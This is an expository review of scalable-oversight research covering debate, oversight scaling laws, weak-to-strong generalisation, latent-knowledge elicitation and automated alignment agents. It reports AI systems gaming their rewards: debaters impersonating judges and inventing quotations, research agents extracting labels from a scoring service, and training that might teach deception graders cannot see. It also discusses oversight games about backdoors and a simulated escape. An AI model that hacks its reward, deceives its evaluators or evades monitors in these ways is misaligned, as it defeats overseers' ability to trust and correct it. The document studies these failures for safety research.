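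*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, the two models should stop competing and work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. This makes the judge's task easier, but it depends on the models cooperating honestly.

### Training with debate

Most of these experiments tested finished models, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate as the reward during reinforcement learning. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution, while in the other the model being trained also acted as a critic and argued against the solution. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted the solution,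 the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that used them as a verifiable reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which would matter to a developer who has no answer key and so can't tell when to stop. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, the familiar pattern of overoptimisation. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and did so in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training.

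The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although its replies used bold text, capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

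In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in the same year, the solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge by raising spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the other team's problems were too easy for its model. Neither experiment shows what would happen on tasks without a definite answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

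### When the gap grows

Debate will have to work with judges much weaker than the systems they oversee. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight fares as this gap widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent, and gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, for its skill in each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

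1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%.

Developers might avoid a large capability gap between overseer and system by working in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general capability, but the oversight game favours overseers enough to give the first overseer an even chance against it. Suppose also that skill in both roles rises point for point with general capability. Oversight in one stage then succeeds 50% of the time. With two stages, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Adding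 stages helps only up to a point, and if the game did not favour overseers, it would lower the overall chance of success.

For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the success rate with the best number of stages and a final system whose general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
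| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate did best because more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. However, that result comes from short factual questions, and on another dataset more capable judges were only slightly more accurate. The setup also assumes that the debaters compete, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The percentages come from curves fitted to games between models from early 2025, so they are better evidence about the relative difficulty of the games than about the chance of controlling a future system.

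### Checking a system without an honest opponent

Debate's theoretical guarantees assume that one side argues for the truth, which may be false if both debaters are copies of the same untrustworthy model. Guan and colleagues avoid this assumption by using the control that evaluators usually have over the computer an AI system runs on. Evaluators can save the system's state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask another question, which the system answers with no memory of the first.

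Suppose an answer depends on 10,000 human judgements, and would stay the same even if up to 5% of them changed. The protocol works roughly like this:

1. The AI system works out the answer and an encoded record of all the judgements behind it. It does not send the record.
2. The checker asks for one small part of the record, restores the system to its earlier state, and asks for another.
3. The checker uses some of these parts to test whether the answer follows from the recorded judgements.
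4. For a random sample, the checker asks whether a person would really make the recorded judgement.

If the answer is wrong but follows from the record, more than 500 of the recorded judgements must be false. A random sample of 60 would miss them all less than 5% of the time. Rewinding stops the system from adapting its later replies to earlier questions, so it can do no better than if it had fixed the entire record in advance.

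Guan and colleagues tested the protocol by replacing human judgement with a simple program that classifies handwritten digits. The checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, even for a calculation that used 67 million, and had less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong answer. After a one-time setup, checking was faster than repeating the calculation for calculations with more than about seven million judgements, and took an eighth of the time for the largest.

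The protocol replaces the assumption of an honest debater with other conditions. Someone must specify exactly how the answer follows from the individual judgements, which nobody can do for most legal or scientific questions. The answer must also stay the same if a small share of those judgements are wrong. The company's records might not meet this condition, because one bribe among thousands of payments can change the verdict. The guarantee also fails if the system can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't rewind. Because the protocol treats human judgement as correct by definition, it can reduce the number of judgements people have to make but can't correct their mistakes.

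### Judgement and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues raise this last problem for scalable oversight in general. Dividing a hard-to-supervise task often leaves smaller questions that still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Existing protocols assume a person can answer each of these correctly, but experts may disagree. Decomposition still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

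Their second objection is that the answers may be hard to put back together. Debate treats a conclusion as a chain of deductions, so one false step is enough to refute it. But an assessment of whether an AI system is safe combines many uncertain findings that may share assumptions, like the ten papers discussed earlier. Even comparing every pair of findings may not reveal the connection. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the results match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

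Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new protocols on questions that specialists can answer but other people can't, to measure how much a protocol helps the non-specialists. Another suggestion is to have an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much information those studies had kept. People would have less to read and fewer connections to work out, but if the original research shared a mistaken assumption, the condensed version could preserve it.

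*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reported that nobody had documented a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. This still appears to be true in early December. The debate training at Google DeepMind was an experiment, and the AI graders that companies use mostly replace a human verdict instead of helping a person reach one. However, companies publish few details of their training, so some may use these methods without saying so.

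Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI-written work to overwhelm reviewers long before individual pieces become too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If those people could not, work on that piece would stop until they could.

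## Proposals for training when no evaluator is reliable

Critique, decomposition and debate all end with a person's verdict. If that verdict is still wrong, developers need a way to get correct behaviour from flawed labels, or from no labels at all. Most proposals assume that a capable model has already learned more about the task than its evaluators know, so training only has to bring that knowledge out. These proposals are all hard to test, because there is no reliable evaluator to check the results.

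### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the fallible human:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the most it could achieve.

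Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger model is right 80% of the time after training on correct labels and 75% after training on the small model's labels. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the larger model did no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it does when trained on correct labels.

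Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles and on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The larger model almost always outperformed its supervisor. The largest models often recovered more than half of the gap on the language tasks, but usually only about 10% on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF.

A model can be more accurate than its labels if the intended concept is easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. But a model can also learn mistakes that follow a pattern, and with unlimited data, a model that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce all of them. When the supervisor was much weaker than the model it trained, the model's accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR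 by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak required correct labels.

One remedy was an extra training term that strengthened the larger model's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but slightly reduced performance when the two models were close in size. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels, helped with chess but not with reward modelling.

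Larger student models copied fewer of their small supervisors' mistakes, perhaps because another model's mistakes are hard to imitate. People may be worse supervisors in this respect, because a language model has read an enormous amount of human writing and may find human mistakes much easier to predict and copy. Human writing also contains many examples of people doing the tasks well, which could make human-level skills easier to bring out than skills no person has.

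PGR requires correct answers both to score the result and to train the ceiling model. Researchers can therefore show that a method works on a test problem, but a developer who has no correct answers must assume that it will also work on theirs.

### Agents that research the problem

A program can calculate PGR, so AI agents can try to raise it. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents at Anthropic (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents had to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, using labels from a model with half a billion parameters. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

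One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, using the supervisor's confidence and whether the larger model had agreed with the label before any training. It corrected the labels based on these estimates, trained the larger model on them, and then used the improved model to correct them again.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it depended on the larger model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect that the way they elicited the model's judgement was too simple.

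The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, so an agent could learn the correct label by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the environment.

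PGR had become a misspecified reward because an agent could raise it without getting better at learning from a weak supervisor. The researchers could spot the tricks because they could read the agents' code and knew what counted as a fair solution. The 0.97 score also comes from a test the agents had queried throughout, so the method's success on the two other tasks is better evidence that it works.

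### Transfer from tasks that people can check

Developers could instead train a model only on tasks that evaluators can judge reliably, and hope that its skill carries over to other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues call the task that developers care about the "true task" and the easier one the "training proxy". For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

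Predicting test results and designing experiments both require an understanding of why models behave as they do, so skill at the first might well transfer to the second. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. Bowkis and colleagues mainly object that nobody can measure the transfer without evaluating the true task. They also doubt that current models' good writing is evidence of transfer from checkable work, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers could have trained models on it directly.

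They see two ways to validate a proxy. One is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict which skills transfer. Such a theory seems far off, since recent work such as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still studies two-layer networks. The other is a better way to evaluate the true task, perhaps through debate. A developer with such an evaluation could train on the true task directly, but it might be cheaper to train on the proxy and use the evaluation only to check the result.

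Transfer can differ greatly even between similar models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one 87% of the time. On the 8-billion-parameter version, it did so only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers needed correct labels for the commands to measure this difference.

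Leike, who works at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026. He reports that simple changes to training made models much better behaved during 2025, according to automated audits and other evidence. He thinks developers only need a model that is about as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model could then work on aligning a superintelligent system, and human researchers could still read and understand its work.

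Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he points out that much alignment research already has a measure of success, such as performance gap recovered (PGR). Where the work requires research taste, developers could collect examples from experts, or let models try many ideas and repeat the most promising experiments.

A published reply to the essay argues that this underestimates the danger of shared mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different errors, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Judgement is also hard to isolate and check, because a model that writes research code makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike answered that people would keep reviewing the important results for some time, and that most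 of the small decisions don't matter much. Another commenter objected that PGR is easy to calculate but doesn't capture the hard part of the problem.

Leike's plan requires less transfer than training a superhuman system would, because experts can provide examples of the same kind of work. Those examples may be unreliable, though, given how often experienced researchers disagreed about proposals in the TASTE benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing transfer on research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The model would make the same judgements the researchers had to make, and the projects' results would show whether it was right. This test would cover only questions that later work has settled.

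### Eliciting latent knowledge

Research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to train models to report information they represent internally but evaluators can't observe, such as a theft that the camera misses in the diamond thought experiment. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the central difficulty as the contrast between a "direct translator" model, which reports what the network represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence available.

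Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 questions that people have answered, and the people got 20 of them wrong. A direct translator with accurate information matches 980 of the answers, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the developers remove the 20 wrong answers, both kinds of model match the remaining 980 and earn the same reward. Which one training produces then depends on the network's inductive biases.

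*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally, using diagrams that relate an agent's training environment to the agent's representation of the world. A variable is latent if the person questioning the agent can't observe it, and the agent is honest if it reports its beliefs accurately. The paper's positive result is that, under certain circumstances, correct feedback during training gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly, but such feedback is hard to provide about things that nobody can observe.

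*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, then asking for behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Developers could train on verdicts from reviewers who had one minute, ten minutes or an hour, each labelled with the time, and then request an answer that would satisfy a reviewer with unlimited time. To test this, they could leave the hour-long verdicts out of training and see whether the model predicts them from the shorter ones. But if all the reviewers share a mistaken belief, the model's prediction of what would satisfy an ideal reviewer may reflect that mistake too.

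Other researchers look for the knowledge inside the network. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows. It builds on experiments with "quirky" models, in which simple probes recovered correct answers from the internal activations even when the model's output was wrong. Researchers could confirm this because they knew the correct answers. The probe for flawed programs showed that such success may not carry over to ordinary training.

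### Labels from coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without external labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. It gives each set the score

score = α × predictability − inconsistencies

Predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. The second term counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. α sets the balance between the two terms.

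The researchers illustrate the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one statement in each of the two pairs can be true, so there are four possible sets of labels. Two of these are hard to predict because they favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other. The other two, the sensible set and its exact reverse, are both consistent, but the sensible set scores higher because the model has learned from ordinary text what "harmless" means.

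The search starts with about eight examples labeled at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, especially early on, so that it can recover from a bad start.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from three sources.

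| Task | Human or benchmark labels | GPT-4o's labels | Coherence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The last task is the most relevant to unreliable evaluators because people guessed a blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time. The researchers knew the right answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. The method brought out an ability that the model would not have learned from human labels.

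The researchers also used coherence to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus. That reward model may make the same mistakes people do, so its scores don't show that the assistant is better where people are wrong.

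Coherence can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such methods work because the most coherent behaviour is the simplest to describe relative to the pretrained model. This also suggests how they could fail. For a model trained only on physics texts from 1870, labels that assume the luminiferous aether exists would probably be perfectly coherent.

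Canavan and colleagues tested several related methods on data designed to be less favourable to them. They tested none that fine-tune the model, as internal coherence maximisation does, but they did test a related method that produces labels of similar accuracy with less compute.

One test added a note to a mathematics problem stating that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the methods had to label politicians' statements and similar claims as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly every method's labels matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. Combining several methods helped only partly.

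Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. Suppose a developer uses one of these methods to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. If the method has picked out something other than lawbreaking, the labels will still look orderly, and the developer will have no answer key to check them against.

A second model can provide a partial check. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how unlikely one model's answer is according to another model. In one example, a Llama model incorrectly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model assigns that year a low probability. On a broad set of exam questions, a random wrong answer scored as more unlikely than a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% when the score was based on the first model's own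 uncertainty. The check needs no labels, but it can't reveal a mistake that both models learned, and measuring how well it works still required an answer key.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

A developer who knows why evaluators make mistakes could still use their feedback by reinterpreting it. If people praise the robot hand because they believe it has grasped the ball, then they value grasping, and training should reward grasping instead of whatever the hand did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea into a mathematical theory.

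The earlier theory by Lang and colleagues required a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré instead describe behaviour by a list of features that matter to the evaluator. Each feature has a value and is present to some degree, so

evaluator's score = sum of (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

true value = sum of (actual strength of feature × value of feature)

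Suppose the two features are grasping the ball and hovering in front of it. An evaluator watches a clip filmed from the front, believes it shows grasping with strength 0.8 and hovering with strength 0.2, and gives it an 8. In a second clip, filmed from the side, the evaluator correctly sees only hovering and gives it a 0. Hovering is therefore worth 0, so grasping must be worth 10 to explain the first score. If the hand was only hovering in the first clip too, the developer can correct that clip's reward from 8 to 0.

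The first clip alone would not have been enough, because a score of 8 also fits an evaluator who values grasping and hovering at 8 each. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about all the observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features the environment allows.

The developer must also know which features the evaluator has in mind, how strongly each is actually present, and what the evaluator believes after seeing each clip. The main theory also assumes that people can state exact scores. Nobody could specify all this for a real person, so Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one. The broader model must be able to represent every set of values and scores that the exact model allows, and it must still leave no ambiguity.

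They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, since some combination of those features might include the evaluator's concepts. The proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments.

To test a belief model, researchers could show evaluators staged clips whose contents are known, predict the scores, and check whether the corrected rewards match what happened. Predicting the scores correctly would be weak evidence on its own because, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, an evaluator who mistakes hovering for grasping can give the same scores as one who likes hovering. Researchers could not stage such a test for work that nobody understands, because they wouldn't know what it contained either.

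### Progress on failures that can be measured

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, Anthropic, August 2026) reports a broader test of AI agents as alignment researchers. Claude agents worked on ten failures one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each failure, they searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model, and used the benchmark results to improve it. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

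On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method outperformed the best human proposal by only 20%. The study's 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run on deception alone. Anthropic therefore treats the comparison mainly as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

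The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

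These results show that agents can reduce a failure once somebody has built a good test for it. They say little about failures that evaluators can't recognise, because the agents improved their methods by watching a score that leaves those failures out. Suppose a model makes 100 deceptive statements, of which graders can recognise 60, and training removes 51 of those 60. The benchmark then reports that 85% of the gap has closed, whatever happened to the other 40:

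| What the training taught | Recognisable statements left | Hidden statements left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be more honest in general | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| To avoid what graders recognise | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| To deceive more subtly | 9 | 70 | 79 |

Success on unseen benchmarks makes it less likely that the agents merely exploited quirks of the original ones, but those benchmarks also cover only failures that someone knew how to test for. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not check whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

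Researchers could partly separate the three cases by training agents on non-specialists' verdicts and then having specialists examine the agents' work. If the specialists also found fewer hidden errors, the training would have improved the work as well as its score. The experiment still requires specialists who can detect the errors.
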